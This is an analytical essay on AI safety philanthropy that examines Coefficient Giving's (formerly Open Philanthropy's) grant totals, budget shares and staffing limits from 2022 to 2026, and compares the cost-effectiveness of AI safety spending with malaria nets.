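The same differences of scope explain most of the gap between the two figures people quote for Coefficient Giving in 2025. The smaller figure, $157 million, covers only technical safety research and had more than tripled in a year. Security and field-building add $194 million, for the total of $351 million in the table. Manifund gave the larger figure as $400 million in the summer and had revised it to $409 million by November. The remaining $50 million or so is probably policy work. Coefficient Giving doesn't mention policy in its description of the $351 million, though it has a team that makes AI governance grants.

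The subtraction is inexact, however, because Manifund added up only the grants that Coefficient Giving had made public, and says it doesn't know how much went unpublished. A good deal is probably missing. Manifund found 226 public grants for 2025, but Coefficient Giving's technical team alone made more than 200 that year. That would leave fewer than 26 for all its training programmes, security projects and policy groups, which is hard to believe given how many of them it funds. The true total for AI is therefore probably above $400 million, even though one of the two funds that Manifund counted covers global catastrophic risks in general and may have paid for some work that has little to do with AI.

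### AI safety's share of the largest funder's giving

A funder's AI safety grants can grow just because it is spending more on everything, so a budget share would show up in AI safety's proportion of total giving. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* puts the total at over $650 million for 2024, which fits the organisation's own statement that giving rose by more than half to over $1 billion in 2025. Berger reported a total of more than $750 million for 2023. Because each total is a minimum, the percentages below are slightly too high.

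| What the count covers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | $750M+ | $650M+ | $1B+ |
| Technical AI safety only | | $46M (7%) | $157M (16%) |
| Public AI safety grants, by McAleese's count | $46M (6%) | $63.6M (10%) | |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | | $168M (26%) | $351M (35%) |
| Public AI grants, by Manifund's count | | | $400M (40%) |

AI safety's share rose on every measure that covers two years. According to McAleese, Open Philanthropy gave away about $2.8 billion from 2017 to his last update, and $336 million, or 12%, went to AI safety. Forbes India reports that global health has received the largest part of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving so far, which is consistent with these figures.

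The broad measure has no value for 2023, but it can be roughly estimated. In 2024 Coefficient Giving's own count was about 2.6 times McAleese's. If the ratio was the same in 2023, his $46 million would correspond to about $120 million, or 16% of the total. This is a guess, since the mix of grants may have changed between the two years. It suggests that the forum commenter who put AI spending at no more than $150 million in the year before early 2024 was about right, and it implies that the share roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025.

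Part of the early rise in AI safety funding came from cuts to other causes. Open Philanthropy's total giving fell by roughly $100 million between 2023 and 2024 while its AI grants grew. It had decided to scale back its donations to GiveWell's recommended charities, and sent them $87 million in 2024.

AI safety's share of Coefficient Giving's spending looks roughly level in 2026, although the dollars have grown a lot. The extra money for health has roughly kept pace with the extra money for AI. GiveWell reported that Coefficient Giving expected its original $175 million commitment to make up a little over 10% of its 2026 giving, so the planned total was somewhat under $1.75 billion. The July increase for GiveWell added $825 million, bringing the total to about $2.5 billion. If AI safety gets the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving expects, its share would be around 40%. The true figure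 is probably lower, because the AI budget seems to have grown since the first plan. If that plan kept AI at its 2025 level of about $400 million, the total would now be over $3 billion and AI's share about a third.

These percentages aren't directly comparable to the 2018 plan's figure of more than half, which covers long-term causes including biosecurity. Biosecurity received $30 million in 2024 and $65 million in 2025. Adding it to the broad AI count brings the total to about 30% of giving in 2024 and 42% in 2025, and including policy grants would bring the 2025 figure closer to half. Spending below the planned share doesn't show that the plan had changed, since a bucket could save money for later. But AI safety's share of total giving kept changing, so it is hard to argue that a fixed percentage limited its funding in these years.

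### How concentrated the money is

Open Philanthropy supplied about 57% of the money from the three funders in McAleese's 2023 figures. In 2024 it supplied 72% of the philanthropic money he counted, partly because SFF's AI grants fell by more than half. In 2025, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it supplied about 74% on Manifund's figures. The two counts differ in coverage, but its share was near three-quarters in both 2024 and 2025, so other donors' giving grew about as fast as its own.

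AI safety money is much more concentrated among funders than grant decisions are. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, slightly more than the number publicly reported for Coefficient Giving, with less than 2% as much money. The LTFF, which is now closing, made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Coefficient Giving committed ten times that amount in August 2026. Someone seeking $25,000 for an unusual idea has therefore had several funders to ask, while an organisation that needs $10 million a year has had very few.

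Smaller funders' giving also varies widely from year to year. SFF gave AI safety $30 million in 2023, $13 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. A group that depended on SFF would have had a bad year in 2024 even if the field's total funding was rising.

Grant totals cannot show whether a good proposal went unfunded. Grant databases omit the applications a funder refused and the organisations that nobody founded because funding seemed unlikely. Telling whether a budget cap or a shortage of staff or applicants limited spending requires evidence about how the funder made its decisions.

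### What governments and AI companies spend

There is no sound current total for what companies spend on AI safety. McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He guessed the size of each safety team, multiplied it by a typical salary, and doubled the result to cover overheads. He thought the estimate was probably low because companies spend heavily on computing power. It is also badly out of date. He assumed that Anthropic had 164 employees and paid its safety staff a median of $360,000, whereas Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter mentions safety jobs at large AI companies that pay millions of dollars a year. A hundred people paid $2 million each would cost $200 million a year, before any spending on computing.

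Government spending on AI safety is hard to separate from spending on other AI research. In 2022 the UK's research funding agency announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, but trustworthy AI was one of several priorities, alongside health, farming and defence. McAleese estimated that universities contribute between $220,000 and $64 million a year to AI safety from outside the usual philanthropic funders, depending on how much related research is included, and settled on about $1 million.

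The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, whose work included regulation and international coordination as well as research. The UK's AI Security Institute also runs a research fund called the Alignment Project. By February 2026 the fund had over £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the total at about $34 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. That total is roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

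## What limited the largest funder's AI grants

A worldview budget cap held AI safety back only if Open Philanthropy would have made more AI grants with a higher cap. AI's share of its giving rose from year to year, so a cap at a fixed percentage is unlikely. But a flexible cap can still limit grants for a year or two, and a funder can pass over good grants for reasons unrelated to worldviews. Most of the evidence comes from Open Philanthropy's own employees. They know why they didn't spend more, though it is more comfortable to blame a lack of staff than to admit they were unwilling to fund more.

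### The pause and the higher bar of 2022

Before 2022, a lack of good opportunities, rather than money, seems to have limited Open Philanthropy's AI grants. Berger (2023) wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the size and number of good opportunities had mostly limited its "longtermist" spending. This portfolio, later called global catastrophic risks, covered AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It had received about 30% of all Open Philanthropy's funding through 2022, and health and wellbeing had received 70%. Berger attributed that split to what staff had found to fund.

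In 2022, Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half, largely because Meta's share price dropped. Then FTX collapsed in November, and organisations that had relied on its Future Fund needed other funding. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how far to raise its funding bar. It still made some urgent grants that looked likely to clear any new bar, and lifted the pause around the end of the year.

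Karnofsky explained the new bar in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023). Team leaders ranked nearly every longtermist grant of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made, and he merged their lists. They sometimes split a large grant into slices, because the first million dollars may do much more good than the next. Karnofsky's team then estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year to use up its longtermist money over 20 to 50 years, assuming that 30–50% of its total money was longtermist. They cut the ranked list into tiers and checked what each cut-off would cost. They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, plus some fifth-tier grants, such as those that took little time to investigate.

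By value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's grants from those 18 months would have ranked in the top four tiers, and about 70% in the top five. Karnofsky's best single guess was that 55% would have met the new bar. A forum commenter counted 142 such grants worth about $235 million, so by that guess the bar would have excluded roughly $106 million. Karnofsky said that falling below the bar didn't make them bad grants.

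The best evidence that a worldview's share limited AI safety grants is that the bar for those grants came from a budget, which was based on an assumed share. With a larger share, the bar would have been lower and some of the excluded grants would have passed. Karnofsky thought it would be better in theory to estimate the value of each grant and make any grant worth more than the weakest one Open Philanthropy would ever fund. But he had tried this, and seen others try, without getting numbers he trusted enough to act on.

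But the pace of spending mattered at least as much as the share. Karnofsky calculated that with a 5% real return on investments, a funder who spends 8% of its starting capital each year will run out in about 20 years, one who spends 5.5% will last about 50 years, and one who spends a bit under 5% will never run out. He wrote that longtermist spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace. This implies that it was about 4% of longtermist capital, low enough for the capital to keep growing forever. Raising the assumed share from 30% to 50% would have allowed two-thirds more spending at the same pace, while moving to the 20-year pace would have allowed twice as much with no change in the share. Karnofsky deliberately kept spending below that pace because he expected good opportunities to grow faster than the money for the next few years.

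Some readers objected that 20 years was too slow if transformative AI might arrive much sooner. Karnofsky replied that a funder might want money in hand during a "crunch time" shortly before such AI arrived, when it would be much clearer what to do. He added that even a 10–25% chance of a longer wait was some reason to hold money back. He would have spent faster if the grants just below the bar had looked strong enough, but after looking over the ranking he didn't think they did. He was judging his own colleagues' ranking by eye, but his conclusion that the money could do more good later is the closest thing on record to an assessment of the marginal longtermist grant in 2023.

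### How firm the shares were

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy began reviewing how to divide money between its two portfolios so that it could make a recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz. In March 2024, Berger reported that the review had favoured catastrophic risks, partly because FTX had collapsed. Open Philanthropy had expected FTX's Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars, and losing it cut the field's expected future funding by more than half. If returns are logarithmic, that should have more than doubled the value of the next dollar.

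The fall in assets also favoured catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy believed that most of its health opportunities were about equally cost-effective and close to its funding bar, while its opportunities in catastrophic risks ranged from far above the bar to far below. A small rise in the bar would therefore rule out much of its health spending but little of its spending on catastrophic risks. Berger added that the speed of AI progress had made him personally think the risks were more important.

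Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, but only if it could find enough grants that cleared the bar it had raised after FTX collapsed. Staff estimated that the supply of work above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. If the growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move the money elsewhere, and it hadn't decided which.

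If budget limits restricted Open Philanthropy's grants in 2023, they also restricted its giving to global health. It had tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2022 but gave $350 million. In October 2023 it committed only $300 million in total for the next three years. GiveWell attributed this to the fall in assets, a shift in strategy toward other areas, and Open Philanthropy's earlier promise of about 75% of its 2024 health and wellbeing money to its own programmes. GiveWell had expanded its research in the hope of raising $1 billion a year by 2025, but now expected to find more cost-effective grants than it could fund.

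Open Philanthropy's plan for AI's share kept changing. In 2018, it expected more than half of its capital to go to long-term causes. In early 2023, it assumed 30–50% for planning, and later that year it set a spending goal that depended on the quality of grants. None of these plans committed it to refusing every grant once spending passed a fixed percentage.

Critics could still argue that Open Philanthropy kept the higher bar for longer than was justified. Karnofsky's team had derived it in a rush from a provisional share, when assets were near their lowest. Open Philanthropy kept it after assets had recovered half of their losses and after the review had concluded that catastrophic risks deserved more. Its spending on those risks hardly grew in 2023. It was spending less than it wanted to and could have lowered its bar to make more grants with money it already had. It chose not to, partly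 to avoid what Berger called the "rashness and profligacy" of the FTX years. Some good AI safety grants may have gone unfunded as a result, but a larger share wouldn't have changed that decision.

### Too few grantmakers

Open Philanthropy's grants to reduce catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff working on them only doubled. Berger concluded that it had hired too slowly and lacked the staff to pursue all the opportunities created by the public's new interest in AI. He expected a hiring round that began in autumn 2023 to add 10 to 15 people, but worried that most would be junior, because few funders had worked on these risks and there were few experienced people to hire.

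The shortage of grantmakers was worst in technical research. A forum user thought Open Philanthropy had perhaps one full-time grantmaker in the area. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants there, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical grants over the previous year or two, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. He added that when his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found.

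Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety in 2024. In March 2025, Berger officially acknowledged that this "rate of spending was too slow" and wrote that the organisation was now playing catch-up. His main reasons for not acting earlier were that it had struggled to hire qualified senior staff and had failed to find an outside expert to run the technical portfolio, and that the results of its earlier technical grants had been disappointing. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed those grants, moved to tracking AI capabilities in 2024, and Favaloro took over late in the year. Work on protecting AI models from theft hadn't had a clear owner in recent years, though Open Philanthropy had recognised its importance early.

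A bigger AI budget would not have fixed either problem. In the failed search, Open Philanthropy was looking for a person, whom it presumably had the money to pay. The disappointment was about the value of technical grants, and staff who think the next one will achieve little won't fund more of them just because their budget has grown. Berger now thinks that judgement was out of date, because more capable AI models had made safety research more productive and Open Philanthropy was slow to notice. AI safety may well have received too little money in 2024, but the error was in estimating the marginal value of AI grants.

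Even if staffing was the limit, budgets could still have mattered, because how many people a funder hires depends on how much it expects to spend. Berger gave an example from Open Philanthropy's health work. In March 2023 it was about to look for someone to lead a programme on lead poisoning, but held off because it didn't know how the review of the two portfolios would change its budgets. It gave the work its own budget line only six months later. Berger later called this kind of caution a mistake. He reported no similar delay in AI, but the same review covered AI, and the big hiring round for catastrophic risks started only that autumn. Uncertainty about how the money would be divided could therefore have delayed AI safety hiring by some months.

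In the forum post *Closing the LTFF*, one of that fund's managers doubts that a shortage of "evaluator hours" is the largest obstacle to giving away billions of dollars well. The manager is more worried about whether people in AI safety notice important considerations that others have missed, and then act on them.

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that had failed to get money from several AI safety funders, criticized the backgrounds of grantmakers in the field. He read the LinkedIn profiles and biographies of staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. A few had worked at mainstream charities, but he found nobody who had made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. He had an obvious grievance, and public profiles can leave things out. But if he is right, the funders caused part of their shortage of grantmakers by not recruiting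 more widely.

### The 2025 increase as a test

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy asked researchers for proposals on a detailed list of technical safety topics. It planned to give at least $40 million over the next few months, and possibly much more. It also changed how it approved these grants so that the team could move faster. That year it gave $157 million to technical safety across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024.

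If a budget cap had held the 2024 total to $46 million, Favaloro's team should have had many excellent proposals it couldn't afford, but he had reported surprisingly few. Berger credited the increase to the call for proposals and said the new approval process had let the team work faster. Neither of these adds money to a budget. On this evidence, Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants were limited mostly by how it looked for grants and how quickly it could process them.

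The increase also casts doubt on Favaloro's claim that good grants were scarce. Researchers don't usually write a proposal until a funder asks for one, so a funder that hasn't asked will see few that are ready to fund. Some of the 200 projects could probably have started in 2024 if Open Philanthropy had asked for proposals a year earlier. But the $111 million increase overstates the value of the good grants it missed. AI models improved over the year, which made more experiments worth doing, and a team can also spend more by accepting weaker proposals.

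The test is confounded because more money became available at the same time. Open Philanthropy's total giving rose by more than half in 2025, and Good Ventures wanted to give faster. If a cap had limited the AI team, a richer Good Ventures could have lifted it in the same year the team changed its methods. Neither Berger nor Favaloro wrote anything that suggests such a cap on technical grants, but both worked for the organisation that would have set it.

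In Coefficient Giving's letter of March 2026, Berger wrote that by early 2025 the main obstacle to progress in technical AI safety was a lack of funding and talent, and no longer a lack of useful research ideas. This shortage does not by itself show that budget caps were the cause. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, had given the area only 7% of its money the year before, which Berger attributed mostly to its own hiring and judgement.

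### Grants that Good Ventures did not want to make

The donors' own preferences ruled out some AI grants. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of smaller areas and, by default, would not enter new ones in the near future, though it still planned to give more in its existing areas. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, which would be under about $40 million a year going by Open Philanthropy's 2023 total of more than $750 million.

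Only some of Good Ventures' restrictions concerned AI. It decided against expanding into research on whether AI systems could have morally significant experiences, usually called work on "digital minds". It also would not fund some AI policy work by groups on the political right. Forum users listed work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp among the other restricted areas. The restrictions therefore applied across worldviews, and a larger budget share for AI safety or animals would not have allowed grants for work on digital minds or shrimp.

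Moskovitz explained the decision in forum comments. He said money was less scarce than his and Tuna's energy, attention and political influence, and that an unusual grant could use up a lot of all three. He hoped other donors would take on the areas Good Ventures was leaving, so that more people shared the work of defending them. He also said AI safety deserved more of his and Tuna's limited resources at the moment. By his account, the exits left more room for mainstream AI safety work.

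The 5% figure probably understates the effect. Open Philanthropy said it would set a higher bar for any grant likely to take up much of the donors' time, so staff would drop some ideas before anyone outside heard of them. Its refusal to fund the Center for AI Policy illustrates such limits. It told the group that it had an especially high bar for organisations that lobby, because political sensitivities and less favourable tax treatment limited the money available for them. It also doubted the group's political skill, so donor caution doesn't fully explain the refusal.

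Good Ventures had partly reversed the decision by October 2025. It was now willing to consider grants on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and a few smaller areas such as research on the long-run future, though only case by case for the time being. Open Philanthropy did not think this changed much in practice, because by then it was advising more donors who could fund such work.

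### More money for health in 2026

The strongest objection to the idea that AI grants had no budget limit is that Coefficient Giving then found more money for health. It renewed its support for GiveWell early and raised it from $100 million a year to $175 million for 2026 (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). One reason was to bring the two organisations' funding bars into line. GiveWell reported that another was that Good Ventures had more money and wanted to spend it sooner.

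Seven months later, Coefficient Giving raised the sum to $1 billion, nearly doubling its total commitments to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. Part of the money went into its largest grant ever, for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with $212 million from Coefficient Giving and $64 million from GiveWell. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the charity evaluator committed $418 million in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026.

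A critic could say a worldview budget was at work when $825 million in new money went to health while AI safety groups were asking for more. Berger's March 2026 letter partly supports that reading. He admitted to some zero-sum decisions across worldviews and wrote that funding still fell well short of the opportunities across Coefficient Giving's focus areas.

But Berger did not say which cause gained and which lost from the zero-sum decision. In 2023, catastrophic risks had gained at GiveWell's expense. The letter also reported that nearly every fund had a higher budget in 2026, and it argued that staff should now think less about marginal trade-offs and more about starting organisations that could use large sums. Berger's worry about AI giving in 2026 was that grantmakers would be too busy to increase it.

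That shortage of time also helps explain why health funding could grow so quickly. GiveWell's own researchers find and check the grants, so Coefficient Giving can give it another $825 million with one decision. Spending that much on technical AI safety would have taken more than 1,000 grants of 2025's average size. A funder with a lot of money and few AI grantmakers could therefore send more to GiveWell without turning down any AI grants.

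Spending on AI also grew very fast in the same months, and Coefficient Giving committed the $352 million in August 2026, just after the increase for GiveWell. A tight yearly budget for AI would probably not have allowed that.

### Yearly spending and lifetime shares

The argument so far is about caps on yearly spending. A lifetime share limits how much of a fortune will ever go to one worldview, and it restricts grantmaking only if that money runs out while there are still grants worth making. Because a team can save what it doesn't spend, a staff shortage in 2024 might have left AI safety with more to spend in 2027.

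Karnofsky's 2023 assumptions allow a rough check of whether a lifetime share could have limited spending. The table applies them to $20 billion, which a forum commenter gave in early 2024 as the minimum for Open Philanthropy's future giving. The yearly sums cover all catastrophic risks.

| Share of the fortune | Yearly spending to last 50 years | Yearly spending to last 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% ($6 billion) | $330M | $480M |
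| 50% ($10 billion) | $550M | $800M |

In 2024 Open Philanthropy's AI and biosecurity grants came to about $200 million, not counting AI policy. Policy grants would have had to exceed $130 million for the total to reach even the lowest figure in the table. A lifetime share of 30% therefore left room for much more spending in 2024. The 2025 total, also excluding policy, was about $416 million, which is within the table's range.

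Coefficient Giving expects to spend $1 billion or more on AI in 2026, which is above every figure in the table. It could sustain that for 20 years only with a fortune of about $25 billion if half went to catastrophic risks, or about $42 billion if 30% did. Moskovitz's investments have grown a good deal since 2024 and other donors are adding money, so the larger fortune is plausible. AI giving may also keep rising, and anyone who expects transformative AI soon would want to spend the money in much less than 20 years.

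From 2026, a lifetime share could begin to limit AI grants. If it does, the July increase for GiveWell will have left less money for AI safety, since $825 million is about ten months of AI grants at the 2026 rate. In 2024, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy expected to revisit how it divided money between its portfolios before the end of 2026.

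## What an extra dollar for AI safety would have bought

Even where a cap stopped an AI safety grant, it did harm only if that grant would have been worth more than whatever the money bought instead. Most of the evidence cited on this compares AI safety grants with each other. A few researchers have tried to compare them with health grants, but their estimates of what AI safety spending achieves differ more than a thousandfold.

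### Good Ventures' dollar and an outside donor's

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy estimated that an outside donor's dollar to AI safety was worth 2 to 5 times as much as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety dollar. Both dollars go to AI safety, so the estimate doesn't show whether the caps left the field underfunded. That depends on whether Good Ventures' next AI safety dollar would do more good than its next health dollar. If the AI safety dollar did only half as much good, an outside donor could still find AI safety grants worth up to 2.5 times the health dollar, but Good Ventures would do more good by moving money from AI safety to health.

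Open Philanthropy gave four reasons why an outside donor's dollar is worth several times as much as Good Ventures'. Three concern things that a larger AI budget at Good Ventures couldn't buy, such as another donor's willingness to make bets that Open Philanthropy's staff would miss. The fourth is that the whole field has too little money for the scale of the risk, so even well-known projects can use more. If that is true, it raises the value of Good Ventures' dollar too, so it can't explain the difference.

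Some of the multiple may come from matching. Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. A donor who counts the good done by both dollars should subtract m, the value of what the Good Ventures dollar would otherwise have funded. If the grantee does exactly as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant, the donor has added 2m − m = m, rather than 2m.

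Open Philanthropy gave no calculation for the range, which appeared in a post inviting people who could give at least $250,000 a year to ask for its advice. It probably knows the available grants better than anyone, but it was also trying to attract donors.

### Grants near the funding bar

Descriptions of grants a funder almost rejects are more concrete. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) gives examples of what the fund would support at different budgets. Its managers score each application from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average score passes a threshold. For the post, they ranked six months of applications, added up their costs from the highest-ranked down, and picked examples at random from each budget level. They blended and altered the examples to keep applicants anonymous.

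| Money for six months | Funding bar | A grant that becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| $1M | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to spend a year on a new way of working out how AI models function internally |
| $5M | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer scientist to change research topic after an earlier grant produced little |
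| $10M | Below 2.0 | $2,000 to send a student to a conference with a paper the managers didn't think mattered much |

The fund's bar was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023. By August it was 2.9, because applications had improved while donations had fallen. For the next six months, the fund had about $1 million in reserves and promised donations, and wanted $5 million.

The grants lower in the table are weaker, and the fund once had enough money to make some of them. Linch Zhang, who co-wrote the post, described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to take an introductory course or pursue a research idea that the managers didn't find compelling. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would have barely passed the bar used before November 2022 and narrowly missed the one that replaced it.

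The scores can't show how quickly value falls, though. Managers score precisely only near the bar, and they mostly judge whether an application will clear it, not how cost-effective it is. A grant that scores 2.9 might be worth 10% more than one that scores 2.0, or ten times as much.

The fund was short of money, but a cap on Open Philanthropy's AI budget doesn't explain the shortage well. The $4 million shortfall was about 0.5% of what Open Philanthropy gave away that year. The fund wanted to depend less on Open Philanthropy, so as a stopgap Open Philanthropy replaced its direct grants with $2 for every $1 from other donors.

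The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024) describes nine more grants at or just below the funding bar, worth $566,000 in total. Seven concerned AI, including $175,000 for a three-year PhD on predicting how AI systems behave, $65,000 for three people to build a test of whether language models pursue goals, and $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to do research at weekends. Several applicants had already published in major venues, so these grants look at least as strong as those in the 2023 table, though the fund fictionalised both sets. There will be little more evidence of this kind, because the fund's managers planned to give away its remaining money in a last round in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

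Sempere considered using the Long-Term Future Fund as a yardstick for other grants to reduce existential risk, but decided against it in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an older piece he published on the forum in July 2026. He wrote that the fund's returns diminish fairly steeply and that the value of its grants varies a lot from year to year. He also thought its record unimpressive, based on research he hasn't published. A donor who agrees with him will care less that the fund ran short of money.

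### Money now or money later

A dollar that didn't go to AI safety in 2022 may have gone there later, in which case the useful comparison is between spending a dollar on AI safety now and spending it in a few years. These options can be compared using models of spending over time. The best spending rates that Cook and Corlouer found for the rest of the decade are listed below, by the expected date of AGI and by how hard AGI is to make safe.

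| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% a year | 30% a year | 35% a year |
| 2040 | 18% a year | 12% a year | 8% a year |
| 2050 | 15% a year | 10% a year | 5% a year |

A harder safety problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close but slower spending if it is far off, probably because a funder with plenty of time can let the money grow until there is enough to make a real difference.

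The model's inputs were Cook's guesses, and he reported spending at least five minutes on each and sometimes no more. He assumed that doubling a year's research spending would add 1.23 times as much knowledge, and that doubling spending on influence over AI developers would add 1.15 times as much influence. He assumed that influence would fade with a half-life of about three years and become more expensive as other groups competed for it. He also discounted the future by 2% a year, mainly to allow for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless. A higher discount rate means spending sooner, and one reader of Cook and Corlouer thought 2% much too high. The same reader noticed that spending in the model peaks after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this counterintuitive result counted against the whole model.

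The assumption about growth has held up worst. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors in effective altruism had $32.3 billion between them, after growth of about 21% a year since 2015. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, accounted for $17 billion of that and lost it within weeks. Without him the total was $15.3 billion, which implies growth of only 6% or 7% a year. Cook and Corlouer had tested a growth rate of 5%, and the best spending rate in that case was lower but still above what funders were spending. The collapse therefore weakens their conclusion but doesn't overturn it.

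They also compared their best plan with spending each year's growth, and found that the best plan was usually only 5% to 15% better. But they assumed capital would grow by 20% a year at first, so spending the growth would mean paying out a fifth of the fortune in the first year. Funders who were spending 3% were spending far less than that.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the post that found lower spending rates, gives its funder a different goal. The funder sets a budget once a decade. If enough research has been done by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder can spend any leftover money on other good things, but if not, everyone dies. Saved money therefore has value after AGI, which Cook and Corlouer leave out. This is probably one reason the post found slower spending.

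Both models also treat research as a single thing that money buys. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* distinguishes between kinds of work. Building an AI safety community in China looks more valuable if AGI is far away, because it will take a long time, whereas detailed plans for using existing techniques look most valuable if AGI is close. Some work that is more valuable if AGI is far away still can't be put off. Two funders with the same forecast could therefore disagree about whether a grant in 2023 was worth more than one in 2027, depending on what each wanted to fund.

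None of this shows how to divide money between causes. Cook and Corlouer wrote that their model has no way to weigh AI safety against other goals, and that it is best suited to use within a portfolio like Open Philanthropy's.

### The comparison with climate philanthropy

Open Philanthropy's estimate that climate receives about 20 times as much philanthropy as AI safety is less reliable than it looks. Combined with its climate figures, that ratio implies that AI safety received $450 million to $750 million in 2024, far more than McAleese counted. On his count, climate received 100 to 170 times as much as AI safety.

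Suppose the larger field does get 20 times as much money, and both fields turn money into good in the same way. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would do 20 times as much good in the smaller field. Under Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does twice the good, it would do about 8 times as much. But nobody has shown that the two fields have the same returns.

A cause's total funding is a poor guide to how much good more money would do. Global health gets far more than AI safety, yet donors can still save a life for roughly $5,000 through the best charities. The comparison with climate is also the wrong one, because an extra dollar for AI safety at Open Philanthropy would have come mostly from health or animal welfare.

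### AI safety and malaria nets in one unit

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, and that a catastrophe caused by AI would cost each of them 40 years of healthy life on average. Lowering the chance of that catastrophe by one basis point saves, in expectation,

8 billion × 40 × 0.0001 = 32 million healthy years.

If it costs $1 billion to lower the chance by that much, then $1,000 buys 32 years of healthy life. Laura Duffy, of the research group Rethink Priorities, estimated in a 2023 report that $1,000 spent on malaria nets buys about 19. On these assumptions, a dollar spent on AI safety does 1.7 times as much good as a dollar spent on malaria nets, without counting people not yet born.

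The weakest part of the estimate is the price of a basis point. The table shows how the results change when that price changes tenfold. The last column, which is close to Duffy's approach, counts everyone who will live in the next 150 years, assuming a constant population of 8 billion.

| Risk reduction from $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000, people alive now | Multiple of malaria nets | Multiple, next 150 years |
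|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 basis points | 3.2 | 0.17 | 0.6 |
| 1 basis point | 32 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 10 basis points | 320 | 17 | 63 |
| 100 basis points | 3,200 | 170 | 630 |

If only people alive now count, malaria nets are six times better than AI safety in the first row, and AI safety is 17 times better in the third. The two are equally good if AI safety spending achieves about 0.6 basis points per billion dollars. Counting the next 150 years lowers that break-even point to about 0.16, so the choice of whose lives to count matters less here than a tenfold error about what the money achieves.

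A $50,000 grant could pay a software engineer to spend several months moving into AI safety, or it could buy about 955 healthy years through malaria nets. To match the nets, the grant to the engineer would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about three in a billion. Nobody can observe an effect that small, and a grantmaker's sense that an applicant is promising gives little idea whether the true figure is three in a billion or three in ten billion.

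Whether 0.6 basis points is a lot depends on the total risk. For someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, or 1,000 basis points, a billion dollars has to remove only 0.06% of the danger, while for someone who puts it at 0.1%, it has to remove 6%. Much of the disagreement about money between AI safety advocates and sceptics may come from their different estimates of the total risk.

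The risk of an early catastrophe also reduces the value of saving lives now, since a child saved by a bed net may die in it anyway. A commenter on *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years?* suggested that someone who expects a 20% chance of doom within 20 years add about one percentage point to their yearly discount rate. The effect is modest. If a saved child would otherwise live 60 more years, a 10% chance that everyone dies in ten years cuts the expected gain to 55 years.

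### How much risk a billion dollars removes

Duffy modelled twelve scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk. In her most cautious one, the project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and if it does, a 45% chance of making matters worse. On average it reduces existential risk by 0.2 basis points per billion dollars, and it does slightly less good than malaria nets even when she counts people over the next 120 to 180 years. In the most favourable scenario that she didn't call implausible, the project reduces risk by 7.2 basis points per billion dollars and does 44 times as much good as nets. She left out diminishing returns, so her figures describe an average dollar more than an extra one, and they cover all existential risks, not only those from AI.

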